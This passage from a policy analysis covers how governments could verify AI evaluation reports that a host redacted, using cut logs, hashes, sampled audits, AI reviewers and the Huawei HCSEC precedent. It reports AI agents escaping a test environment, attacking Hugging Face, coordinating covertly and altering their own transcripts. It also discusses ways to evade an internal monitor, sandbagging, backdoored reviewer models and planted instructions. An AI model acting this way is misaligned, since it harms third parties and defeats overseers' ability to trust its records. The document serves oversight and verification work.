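- The removals make the model look more dangerous or more capable than the full evidence does.

The host approves four sentences in advance, and the evaluator's choice among them conveys two bits of information. The host should have no power to change that choice.

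The evaluator has to judge the cuts together as well as separately. Suppose a reader of the published text would put the chance that a model can do something dangerous at 10%. The host has removed ten unrelated pieces of evidence, each of which is 1.2 times as likely to turn up if the model has the ability as if it doesn't. One such piece would raise the reader's estimate only to about 12%. All ten would multiply the odds by

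1.2^10 ≈ 6.2,

which raises the estimate to about 41%. An evaluator who asked of each cut whether it was important on its own would answer "no" ten times and publish a misleading statement.

The statement should come with a short account of who read the draft, what they could remove and who made the final decision. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes a standard format for reporting this kind of background, found that most of the existing evaluation reports it examined omitted crucial facts such as conflicts of interest and the type of access the evaluators had.

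### A log of cuts with reasons

A log lets readers examine the pattern of cuts themselves, whereas even a good statement leaves them relying on the evaluator's overall judgement. The host already has to list its proposed cuts and cite an agreed entry for each, so producing a log takes little extra work. The invented example below shows what a published log might look like.

| Cut | Place | Agreed entry | Host's reason | Evaluator's response | Outcome |
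|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Section 3, paragraph 2 | Computing hardware | Combined with the speed given elsewhere, it reveals the model's size | Accepted | Number of chips removed |
| 2 | Section 4, paragraph 3 | Training methods | A competitor could copy the method | Accepted | Description removed |
| 3 | Section 4, paragraph 3 | Reasoning text | The passage quotes too much of it | Contested, because the score would look too low | Paraphrase in place of the quotation |
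| 4 | Section 6, paragraph 1 | Capability level | The exact score would help a rival | Contested, because a range would be enough | Score removed, and the statement records that this mattered |

A log discourages the host from giving vague reasons, because the host knows that foreign officials will read them. It also shows how often the evaluator objected and was overruled, which METR's pilot did not disclose. The host can fairly ask to shorten an entry that reveals too much. From the first entry above, for example, a reader could learn that the hardware and the speed together would be revealing. A fuller log can stay at the secure site with the original.

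Officials can also check redactions for bias. Before the host sees the draft, the evaluator marks each paragraph as favourable or unfavourable to the host and seals the markings. Suppose 20 of 80 paragraphs are unfavourable, and the host makes cuts in ten paragraphs, seven of them unfavourable. If the cuts had nothing to do with the findings, we would expect only two or three of the ten to be unfavourable, and seven or more would be unfavourable about once in 570 cases. This is a good reason to examine those seven cuts more closely, but it does not prove that the host is hiding bad news. Unfavourable paragraphs may contain more secrets, because an evaluator may need more technical detail to explain a failure than a success.

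### Sealing the original

Every later check depends on the full draft surviving unchanged. Both sides have already recorded the frozen draft's hash and sealed a copy at the site. If the evaluator also publishes the hash, anyone can later check whether a text presented as the original is authentic. Both sides should calculate the hash, because the evaluator could otherwise make up a 64-character string that carries a message.

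Readers can recover a short redacted passage from a plain hash by guessing. Suppose the public version reads "It completed [removed] of 60 tasks" and the log gives the hash of the full sentence. There are only 61 possible scores, so a reader can hash the sentence with each one and find the match in less than a second. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the passage before hashing it, and to keep the number with the sealed text. With 256 random bits, there are about 10^77 possible numbers to try for each score.

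If the two sides treat each paragraph this way, they can reveal the paragraphs one at a time. After two years, the host might release paragraph 12 and its random number while keeping paragraph 13 secret. Readers could then confirm that the released paragraph is the one the evaluator wrote.

The hash doesn't show whether the paragraph was true. It also can't stop the host from destroying the sealed copy, which would leave nothing to compare with the hash. Sending an encrypted copy abroad would prevent that, but the host would have to trust the encryption for decades. Cankaya uses hashes in a similar way in a proposal for how rival states could check each other's AI computers. That proposal bars confidential data from leaving the site, even encrypted. The agreement should probably require two sealed copies in separate buildings and treat the loss of both as a breach.

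### Showing the full version to a few readers

An independent reader of the unredacted report can check the evaluator's redaction statement. In the pilot, METR both wrote the report and judged whether the cuts mattered. A separate reader has no attachment to the text and does not depend on the host for another visit.

Companies already let quite a few people see the material they redact. Anthropic made the unredacted Opus 4.6 report available to an internal team that tests its arguments, to its technical staff more broadly and to some outside reviewers. METR started its 2025 review with a small group and later received permission to share information about the review with the rest of its core staff. A state will want far fewer people to see such material, because it cannot undo the disclosure once a foreign official has read it.

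The one or two officials whom the host admits to read the full text should first read the redacted version and write down how likely they think it is that the model exceeds each agreed threshold. They would then read the full version and estimate again. If an estimate rises from 30% to 60%, the redactions clearly mattered. The two governments could agree beforehand that any change of more than 10 percentage points counts as material, and the officials would report back only whether the change was material.

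The method works badly if the reader knows little about AI, because they may not notice what a missing number implies. Specialists make the best readers, but the host also has the most reason to worry about what they will remember. The host will want a right to reject candidates, and the evaluator's government should limit the number of rejections so that the host can't keep rejecting people until it gets one it doesn't worry about.

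### An arbiter for disputed cuts

If the evaluator believes a redaction does not fit the agreed entry and the host insists that it does, an arbiter would decide. Two rival states have no neutral body like the OPCW's secretariat to turn to, but they could form a three-member panel. Each government would name one member, and those two would choose a chair from a third country.

Finding the chair would be difficult because the person must understand AI well enough to tell a real secret from a pretext and be acceptable to both governments. Many qualified people have worked for an American or Chinese company, and the third country may want the secrets for itself.

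The panel's powers are just as difficult to set, because a host that insists on the final say over its secrets will not let a foreigner order their release. The panel could still give a written opinion, limited to whether the entry covers the redaction and whether a narrower one would be enough. The host could override that opinion, but the log would record each override, and governments could draw conclusions from repeated overrides in a report.

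The panel could decide faster, and learn less, if the host and the evaluator each submitted wording for the disputed passage and the panel had to pick one version without changing it. Major League Baseball settles salary disputes this way. Each side has a reason to be moderate, because an extreme proposal is likely to lose.

### Checking a few cuts later

The two governments can discourage dishonest redactions by examining only a sample of them. In Cankaya's system, the host stores its records and hands over only their hashes, so that the other side can later demand to have a random selection examined. Redactions can be checked the same way. Some months after the visit, a cleared reader would return to the site, open a few of the sealed passages and compare them with the reasons in the log.

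Suppose a host made 30 cuts, of which three were dishonest. If the reader opens five at random, the chance of finding at least one of the three is

1 − (25 × 24 × 23) ÷ (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 43%.

Checking ten redactions raises the chance of detection to 72%. A host that does this on four visits, with five redactions checked each time, has about a 10% chance of escaping detection.

Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography: such checks deter a party that wants to cheat in secret if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for being caught is greater than the expected gain. With a 43% chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than 2.3 times what the host gains by cheating. That may be true when the host is hiding a small embarrassment, but perhaps not when it is hiding that a model can attack power grids. The evaluator should therefore be able to add a few redactions of its choice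 to the random selection, because it can usually guess from the log which ones matter most.

A bad redaction may also be an honest mistake, such as a nervous official cutting too much. Cankaya similarly argues that if the parties to an agreement excuse every anomaly in monitoring equipment, cheating becomes safe, but if they treat every anomaly as a violation, the agreement soon collapses. The first response to a bad redaction should be to restore the text and check more of the redactions. An accusation should follow only if the problem keeps happening.

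These checks come too late to correct the original report. If a government must decide this month whether a rival's model is dangerous, learning next spring that a redaction was dishonest will not help it decide. The checks can help with that decision only if the prospect of them led the host to redact more honestly.

### An AI reviewer that the two sides then erase

A human reviewer would remember any secrets in the test transcripts. Reading a thousand transcripts of 100,000 characters each would also take one person about 1,100 hours, or 28 working weeks, at 250 words a minute. An AI reviewer could read all of them during the visit, answer one agreed question, and then be erased along with everything it had read.

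The guarded room of computers that Cankaya proposes would be a good place for this. The proposal avoids human inspection wherever possible, partly to protect secrets and partly because millions of computing jobs could need screening each day. *Agentic Witnessing* describes a true-or-false auditor with a similar aim.

To review redactions, the two sides would check the drafts against their hashes, then load the full draft, the redacted version, the transcripts and the agreed list of secrets. They would ask the AI whether a reader of the redacted version would reach the same conclusions as a reader of the full one. The AI would answer "yes", "no" or "unclear", and no other information would leave the machine. Both sides would then watch technicians wipe or destroy the memory and drives.

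The host has to believe that the reviewer can't leak information. A single answer chosen from three options carries less than two bits, so the greater danger is that information remains on the machine or escapes as a hidden signal. Keeping the machine on the premises and crushing it afterwards would address the risk of leftover data more convincingly than relying on software to confirm a successful wipe.

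The evaluator's government has to believe the answer, which is harder. It must know that the computer ran the agreed model, which protected hardware can only partly guarantee when the host controls the building. It must also know that the model is impartial. A developer could train a model to approve redactions whenever a certain phrase appears, and the other side might not find this by examining the weights. Instructions planted in the documents could mislead even an impartial model.

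Neither government is likely to trust an AI reviewer that the other has built. An openly available model is a possible compromise, since both can download and test it, but the host could then test unfair cuts on its own copy before submitting them. Cankaya warns that a state can try out attacks in secret on a copy of the equipment. If the reviewer wrongly approves 10% of unfair cuts, and its errors on differently worded versions are independent, a host that tries 20 versions has an 88% chance of finding at least one that passes. The two sides could make this harder by agreeing on several models and drawing one at random after the host has made its final cuts.

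They could also let each side bring its own reviewer and release both answers. Each government would then rely on a model it trusts, and the host would have to contain only the other one. However, to cross-check the answers on several computers, as Cankaya suggests, the evaluator's government would have to load its model onto a rival's machine, so it could use this protection only with a model it was willing to lose.

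The reviewer would make mistakes even if nobody cheated. Suppose one report in five has been unfairly cut, and the reviewer misjudges 10% of fairly cut reports and 10% of unfairly cut ones. When the reviewer approves a report, the chance that the cuts were unfair falls from 20% to about 3%, which is useful. When the reviewer objects, there is still about a 31% chance that the cuts were fair, which is too high to justify a diplomatic accusation.

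Cankaya's paper is a working draft that asks experts to find its faults. The hardware still has unsolved problems, and an AI reviewer would add the problem of judgement. In a first agreement, the AI reviewer would be best used to show a cleared human reader the three or four redactions most likely to have changed the meaning. The human would then read those passages and decide. A biased AI reviewer could therefore waste the reader's time or miss a bad redaction, but it could not clear the report by itself.

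## How review goes wrong and how it shows

Redaction logs and AI reviewers can only help with material that was in the evaluator's draft. If the host withheld evidence from the evaluator, or the evaluator left out a criticism in the hope of being invited back, outsiders have to look for other signs.

Two investigations at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 provide most of the evidence. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, to investigate the agents' behaviour. In a separate investigation, one employee from each organisation tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

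### A scope that leaves little to redact

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms of their Hugging Face investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They state at the start of the report that, apart from the cuts they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

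That statement is reassuring only about evidence within the scope of the investigation. OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from the last week of that period. According to OpenAI's public account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise the company's systems after 13 July, so the problem lasted at least seven weeks.

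The two sides also agreed on seven questions, six of which closely resembled ones METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. It is a fair question, but the answer could shift some of the blame away from the company.

Three topics on METR's original list were out of scope: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. A government deciding how much to worry about the next model would probably want those answers most. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or the company's own inquiry.

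Many exclusions and few redactions are a sign that the scope left out material the host would otherwise have redacted. Readers could see the exclusions in this case only because OpenAI had agreed at the start that the investigators could describe them.

Comparing accounts can also show what a host left out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's own report, published on the same day, omitted the exact prompt OpenAI had given the agents. The report also contained much less technical evidence than the account Hugging Face had published in July. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work. A victim with its own records is a valuable check on a host, but most hosted evaluations will not have such a victim.

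Readers can also compare what the host delivers with what it promised. When OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors in November, it said they fulfilled commitments under a White House accord. Mowshowitz thought this plausible but pointed out that the company no longer mentioned Altman's much stronger September pledge.

### Was the investigation independent?

Some critics argued that nobody should call the Hugging Face investigation independent. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the records, could delete any non-public finding and would decide whether to invite the investigators again. The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and said was unavailable even to its own researchers. They had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in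 the incident. In a letter to the company on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI "may have limited an independent audit".

Others replied that OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice when they raised problems with the data. The report also contained damaging findings that a company intent on a whitewash would hardly have let through. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

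The reply is convincing about the conclusions but not about the scope. Unfavorable findings about one week in July don't show what happened in May or late July. OpenAI also had less to gain from suppressing the findings than a host usually does, because it had admitted responsibility on 21 July and Hugging Face had published its own evidence. The investigators seem to have reached their own conclusions about a part of the incident that OpenAI chose. A state could offer a rival the same arrangement, letting evaluators examine and report freely on one version of a model while keeping them away from a more dangerous one.

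### Missing and altered records

Even within the agreed scope, an evaluator may receive only some of the records. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators about 285 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators could ask for more but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

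Wijk and colleagues measured how much was missing from the transcripts by checking them against the messages that the agents had posted to one another. An agent must have written each message, so a complete set of transcripts would show every message being written. The investigators picked 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could find the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six.

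Even this small sample showed a serious problem. If the transcripts had covered 90% of the activity, the chance of finding the writers of only six or fewer of the 15 messages would have been about three in a million. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

The investigators had earlier asked for broader data but offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gap clearly. OpenAI accepted because collecting everything would take too long. After the investigators' second draft explained that they might be missing important events, OpenAI invited them back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI had selected the transcripts with a simple search that the investigators could understand and check. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 99 to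 an agent in the set, so we can be about 95% confident that agents outside the set wrote no more than 5% of the messages.

The investigators had no power to demand the data, but they could estimate how much was missing and say so in the report, subject to OpenAI's redactions. A host that expects to read in the report that the records cover 30% of the activity has a good reason to find the rest.

The fuller records changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that some agents had altered their own transcripts. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained alterations. The investigators noticed only small alterations, but could not rule out larger ones that were harder to spot. They also thought it possible, though unlikely, that agents had changed some messages before OpenAI copied them on 20 July.

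An AI model under evaluation may falsify the records even when the host is honest, a risk that weapons inspectors don't face from a warhead. The host and evaluator should therefore keep at least one log that the model cannot access, and the evaluator should test that restriction before relying on the log.

An evaluator could also cross-check records in an ordinary hosted test by comparing the list of test runs with the computers' record of when their chips were busy. If the chips worked for 90 hours and the listed runs account for only 60, the host needs to explain the other 30. The method fails if the host removes the same episode from both records.

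### Conclusions without their evidence

When a host redacts a file badly, as the American military did when it covered text with black boxes, readers can recover the missing words and judge whether the cut was justified. Otherwise, they have only the surrounding text to judge by. Readers should be most wary of a number or judgement left in the text after the reasons for it have been removed.

In one example from the Hugging Face report, the investigators estimated how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because of technical resets. Their calculation gave 7.5%, but they believed this was too high and put the loss at 3–4%. OpenAI redacted part of the method and their reasons for thinking the result too high, citing intellectual property. The exact figure matters little here, and two of the 100 sampled messages came from periods lost in resets, which supports a low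 estimate. But if an evaluator halved a model's score on a hacking test for reasons the host had redacted, the hidden reasoning could determine whether the model crossed an agreed threshold.

OpenAI also limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts, and the company let them publish thirty. The investigators chose the thirty they considered most important and paraphrased some of the others. Curly brackets mark each paraphrase, and angle brackets mark words whose meaning the investigators were unsure of. They left out at least one excerpt because they did not understand it well enough to paraphrase it.

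A limit on the number of excerpts is better for the evaluator than a veto over each one, because a limit does not let the host block the most embarrassing excerpts. This holds only if the evaluator chooses the excerpts and the host has no other way to remove them. OpenAI had another way, since it could redact anything non-public.

The audit of OpenAI's monitoring system involved more sensitive material. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of unusually deep access, from 21 July to 11 August. Rein and Kaufman could read the company's internal code and documentation and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Their 61-page internal report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. According to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026),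 Rein and Kaufman worked with an escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

METR published an account of the work on 22 October. Constantin reports that OpenAI had redacted the details of one way to defeat the monitoring, including the steps, which seems reasonable. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs. Outsiders therefore have to trust the company about them, and flaws may remain elsewhere because OpenAI's claim covers only production safeguards.

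The only established facts are that OpenAI removed this material and that METR disclosed the removal. The missing passage might contain only instructions for an attack, or it might also show that the company had made an elementary mistake. Readers can't judge the cut without seeing the passage, whether they assume the best or suspect a cover-up.

### Delay

Delay is easy to measure if the evaluator publishes the dates, but hard to interpret. The monitoring audit ended on 11 August, and the public account appeared 72 days later. The account described the system as of 21 July or earlier, so its description was at least three months old when it was published. OpenAI was already making changes by 21 July, and the evaluators did not assess them.

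Some of that delay was probably justified, because publishing a weakness before the company had repaired it would have been irresponsible. The dates don't show how much of the time went on repairs, writing or arguments over the text. A government relying on such a report would want that breakdown, because an obstructive host can always describe its delay as time for repairs.

The Hugging Face investigators published a much more detailed timeline. The table shows the main drafts.

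| Draft sent to OpenAI | OpenAI's reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 2 August | A revised draft, then a second visit |
| 7 August | 12 August | A third visit, with nearly complete transcripts |
| 19 August | 20 August | Further changes by the investigators |
| 21 August | 24 August | Publication on 26 August |

OpenAI answered each of these drafts within one to five days. It held them for about ten of the 25 days between the first draft and publication. The investigators spent much of the remaining time on new data and rewriting, which made the report far better. A reader checking for obstruction should look for long periods in which the host has the draft and no new evidence arrives. An agreement between states should therefore require the log of cuts to show when each side received the draft and returned it.

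More rounds also give the host more chances to ask for changes. OpenAI sent redactions on 12, 20 and 24 August. A cut requested on 24 August would be harder to contest than one requested on 12 August, because the evaluator would have to accept it or delay a report that was otherwise ready. The host should have to propose all its cuts in the first round, except cuts to new text.

### Evaluators who want to come back

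An evaluator may soften a report without any request from the host. Wijk and colleagues admitted in a footnote that, while investigating, they were aware their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents. This affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their claims and conclusions. Similar concerns had affected such decisions in METR's pilot with four companies.

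They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Such changes can matter even when they leave every fact in place. "The model refused 95% of dangerous requests" and "the model helped with one dangerous request in 20" describe the same result, but a minister who reads only the first page would react to them very differently.

Finished reports rarely contain reliable signs of self-censorship. Wijk and colleagues thanked OpenAI several times and called the exercise an excellent precedent. They may have been sincere, but readers can't tell sincere praise from tactful praise. The best evidence is an admission from the evaluators, so honest evaluators can look more compromised than those who keep quiet. A government should not hold such an admission against them, and should worry more about an evaluator who depends just as heavily on the host and never mentions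 it.

Before the host reads the draft, the evaluator could list the three findings that worry it most and seal the list with the frozen draft. A cleared reader could later check whether those findings were still prominent in the published version. If the most worrying one had moved from the summary to an appendix, the evaluator would have to explain why. However, evaluators who expect someone to check the list might soften the list too.

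A government can also ask its own evaluators in private, after they return home, whether they toned down any passage to avoid jeopardizing their next visit.

### Employees who are afraid to talk

Evaluators need employees to tell them which records exist and what they mean. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found many of them forthcoming. If employees come to believe such conversations are dangerous, evaluators will learn less, and the host will therefore have less to redact.

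About five weeks after the Hugging Face report came out, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact for the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the incident, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

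OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

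The three researchers disputed this. Korbak reported being told, only orally, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Wang said OpenAI had objected to Wang's access to an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had granted that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not completed a request to remove it. Balesni believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. Their joint letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. All three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's latest model to the press.

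The public record establishes that OpenAI dismissed METR's contact and that the two sides disagree about why, but not that the company was retaliating. The reasons Korbak and Wang say they received differ, which would fit separate breaches of policy but also a search for pretexts. OpenAI has not published the results of its investigation, but a company might keep personnel matters private whether its case was good or bad.

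The dismissals may have the same effect on other employees regardless of who is right. The letter said that such abrupt dismissals were discouraging openness at the company and that some employees were afraid to speak up. This is the view of three people with a grievance, although they knew the staff well. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

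OpenAI did not end that work, and it named METR as one of its embedded assessors in November. Reuters found that OpenAI had other reasons for wanting tight control over evaluators, so the evidence is too weak to blame the dismissals for the assessors' limited access to employees.

During a visit, an evaluator can look for signs that employees are afraid. They may decline interviews, ask to answer only in writing, bring a manager or give answers that match almost word for word. Each of these has an innocent explanation, such as a lawyer's routine advice. The evaluator should record how many people it asked to interview, how many agreed and who else was in the room. If eight out of ten agree on the first visit and two out of ten on the second, the evaluator's government should ask why fewer agreed.

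On a visit between rival states, an employee who says too much may face prison, not just dismissal. The host should therefore give each contact a signed list of the topics they may discuss, with a copy for the evaluator. The contact can refer any other question to the official leading the host's side. The list would protect an employee who followed the rules, and it would help a host with a genuine complaint show which rule the employee had broken.

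## How the evaluator's government can judge a cleared report

The host has an interest in what a cleared report says. Before the report reached the evaluator's government, the host decided what to show the evaluator, read the draft and made cuts. The report is still evidence, but a host can doctor a report of bad results so that it contains exactly the same words as an honest report of good ones. An official's trust in a cleared report should therefore depend on what the host could have removed and whether the removal would be visible.

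### When silence means bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Both assumed that the seller can stay silent but cannot lie, for instance because the buyer can check the claim later. They concluded that the seller will reveal the truth, because a sceptical buyer will assume the worst if the seller stays silent.

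Suppose four hosts have models that complete 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and each host wants its model to look harmless. If none of them publishes, a reader who knows the four scores but not which host has which will guess the average, 25%, for each model. The hosts at 10% and 20% would therefore do better to publish. Once they have, the reader's guess for the other two rises to 35%, so the host at 30% publishes too. The reader can then infer that the remaining host's model scored 40%.

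An agreement can turn this reasoning into a rule. Baker and colleagues note that governments could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate with verification, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. The presumption seems fair when a state refuses an agreed visit altogether.

This argument is harder to apply to a cut in a report. It assumes that the host has the information, that releasing it costs the host nothing, and that readers know both. But hosts ask for release review because releasing some information is costly. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia, who studied companies' financial reporting, showed that when disclosure is costly, companies withhold middling news as well as the worst news, so readers cannot tell which kind was withheld.

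To see how much this matters, suppose there are 100 hosts at each of the four scores, and half of each hundred cannot publish for honest reasons. Those 200 hosts stay silent whatever their scores. The other hosts at 30% and 40% now prefer to stay silent too, because they can hide among the honest ones. The average score of the silent hosts is

(50 × 10% + 50 × 20% + 100 × 30% + 100 × 40%) ÷ 300 ≈ 28%.

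Silence used to prove that a host had the worst score. Now it suggests a score only slightly above the overall average of 25%.

Readers may also be less sceptical than the theory requires. In laboratory games that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin described in 2021, people who received no report tended to guess that the hidden number was better than it was.

### What a clean report is worth

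Suppose that before a visit, an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. The evaluator's test detects the ability 80% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. The evaluator's government then receives a clean report, one with no sign of the ability.

It is easiest to imagine 1,000 such visits. In 300 of them the model has the ability. The test finds it in 240 and misses it in 60. The other 700 models do not have it, so there are 760 clean results, 60 of them wrong. If the host never hides a bad result, the chance that a model with a clean report has the ability is

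60 ÷ 760 ≈ 8%.

Now suppose hosts hide half of the bad results without leaving a trace. Another 120 dangerous models get reports that look clean, and the chance becomes

(60 + 120) ÷ (760 + 120) ≈ 20%.

If hosts hide every bad result, all 1,000 reports look clean and the chance is

300 ÷ 1,000 = 30%.

The official is back at the original estimate, and the visit has taught the government nothing.

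An official rarely knows how often a particular host hides results. An official who thinks the host is equally likely to hide everything or nothing should also arrive at about 20%.

The general formula, where p is the chance before the visit, d is the test's detection rate and h is the share of bad results that the host hides, is

chance after a clean report = p × (1 − d(1 − h)) ÷ (1 − p × d(1 − h)).

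The detection rate d and the share h of bad results that the host hides affect the answer only through d(1 − h), the chance that the evaluator finds the ability and gets to report it. If the detection rate is 80%, a host that hides half of the bad results weakens a cleared report as much as an honest host whose restrictions cut the rate to 40%. Officials therefore have as much reason to worry about limited access as about redactions.

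The example's starting estimate of 30% is a judgement, and an official who started at 10% would end at about 2%, 6% or 10% in the three cases. The 80% is hard to estimate for a model that may underperform on purpose. Assuming no false alarms is reasonable if the model completed a dangerous task, but less so if the evaluator inferred the ability from the model's reasoning text. The example also assumes that the evaluator cannot tell the government that something is missing.

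### What marking the cuts adds

Now suppose that every cut leaves a visible mark. Hosts with bad results still remove all of them, so the 240 reports that would have revealed the ability now have marks instead. Hosts also cut material from 40% of the clean reports for honest reasons, such as protecting a training method, which adds 304 marked reports. If these cuts are unrelated to whether the test missed the ability, they affect the reports on 24 of the 60 dangerous models that the test missed and 280 of the 700 safe ones.

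| Report | Models with the ability | Models without it | Chance of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 36 | 420 | 36 ÷ 456 ≈ 8% |
| At least one mark | 240 + 24 = 264 | 280 | 264 ÷ 544 ≈ 49% |

The hosts still hide every bad result, as in the worst case above, but an unmarked report is now as good as one from a host that never hides anything. A marked report is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that the model is unsafe, since slightly more than half of the models with marked reports are safe.

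A mark is stronger evidence of the ability when honest hosts rarely make cuts. If they cut 10% of clean reports, a marked report implies a 78% chance of the ability. If they cut 90%, it implies a 32% chance, barely more than the official believed before the visit. A short list of permitted cuts makes honest cuts rarer, so it helps the evaluator's government even if every cut on a longer list would be honest.

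A truthful redaction statement helps even more. If the evaluator can say that the removed material made no difference to its conclusions, the official can tell the 304 harmless cuts from the 240 harmful ones. The chance for a marked report with that statement falls from 49% to

24 ÷ 304 ≈ 8%.

The official should check in particular whether honest cuts fall at random and whether the redaction marks show everything the host hid. Honest cuts may be more common in reports on the most advanced models, which probably have both more secrets and more dangerous abilities. The marks show only what the host removed from the draft, so the official should treat withheld records or a concealed model as hiding that the marks don't show.

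### A test centre that Huawei paid for

The most complete real example of a government relying on tests at a foreign company's own site is in British telecoms. In 2005 BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone and internet network, signed a contract with Huawei, a Chinese maker of network equipment. British officials feared that the Chinese state could exploit flaws in the equipment to spy on the network or disrupt it. At the government's suggestion, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury in 2010. Engineers there look for security flaws in Huawei's products and their source code, the form of a program that people can read. Huawei owned the site, paid for it and employed the engineers.

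The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) harshly criticised this arrangement. The committee, which oversees Britain's intelligence agencies for Parliament, had assumed that GCHQ, the agency responsible for cyber security, ran the centre. Huawei did not begin releasing all the necessary code until March 2012, more than a year after the centre opened. The committee concluded that a "self-policing arrangement" was highly unlikely to provide enough assurance, or to be seen to provide it, and wanted GCHQ to employ the engineers.

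The UK Government agreed to a review, which kept the engineers on Huawei's payroll. According to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), this was the best way to guarantee full access to products, code and designers, because anyone else would have been hindered by Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers. The government accepted an apparent conflict of interest in return for access, and added more supervision to compensate. GCHQ would lead in appointing senior staff, outside auditors would check the centre's independence every year, and a new Oversight Board would report to the National Security Adviser, the prime minister's senior official on security.

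A GCHQ official chairs the board and a Huawei executive is deputy chair. Members try to reach consensus, but GCHQ has the final say. The terms forbid members to disclose confidential information without its owner's consent, but this does not override the board's duty to report to the National Security Adviser. The Adviser decides how widely to distribute the report. Huawei therefore could not use confidentiality to keep a finding from ministers.

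The board did redact two annexes when it published its terms in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015), citing commercial sensitivity for each. It said that one, on how Huawei should deliver information to the centre, was appropriate. It didn't say this about the other, Huawei's letter granting the centre its operational independence, which readers had more reason to want to see.

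### The bad news came out

The 2015 report found that the centre had met its obligations to provide assurance that Britain had sufficiently mitigated the risks from Huawei's equipment. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* offered "only limited assurance", partly because Huawei's headquarters had sent the centre only a subset of the source code for its products. When the company delivered the code again, every new package contained more than before.

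The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* was harsher, describing "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. In 2018 the centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. The centre also could not be sure that the code it examined was the code running in British networks. An AI evaluator has the same problem if it cannot show that the model it tested is the one the host uses. The law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), called the Board's report the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's security by any national government to date.

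Every member of the board, including Huawei's representatives, agreed to this report, and the board saw no need for a confidential annex. The representatives' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because GCHQ could have overruled them and refusing would have looked bad. Publication of the findings is much stronger evidence that Huawei could not control the report.

GCHQ had told the parliamentary committee that the centre managed its technical staff entirely by itself. But the first outside audit, by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, found that Huawei's British management had been setting the engineers' annual bonuses and telling the centre's managers only afterwards. The board judged the risk low, but had the managers review the bonuses in future. Engineers may well hesitate to report a damaging finding if they expect the company they are examining to set their bonuses.

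The audits had a narrow scope, which the board published. The auditors checked areas such as budgets, hiring, purchasing and reporting. They did not assess the quality of the technical work, the security of the building and its computers, or whether the arrangement as a whole was sensible. GCHQ reviewed the technical work separately. An official who read only that the audit had found "no major concerns" could easily have thought it covered much more.

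### Why people could believe the centre

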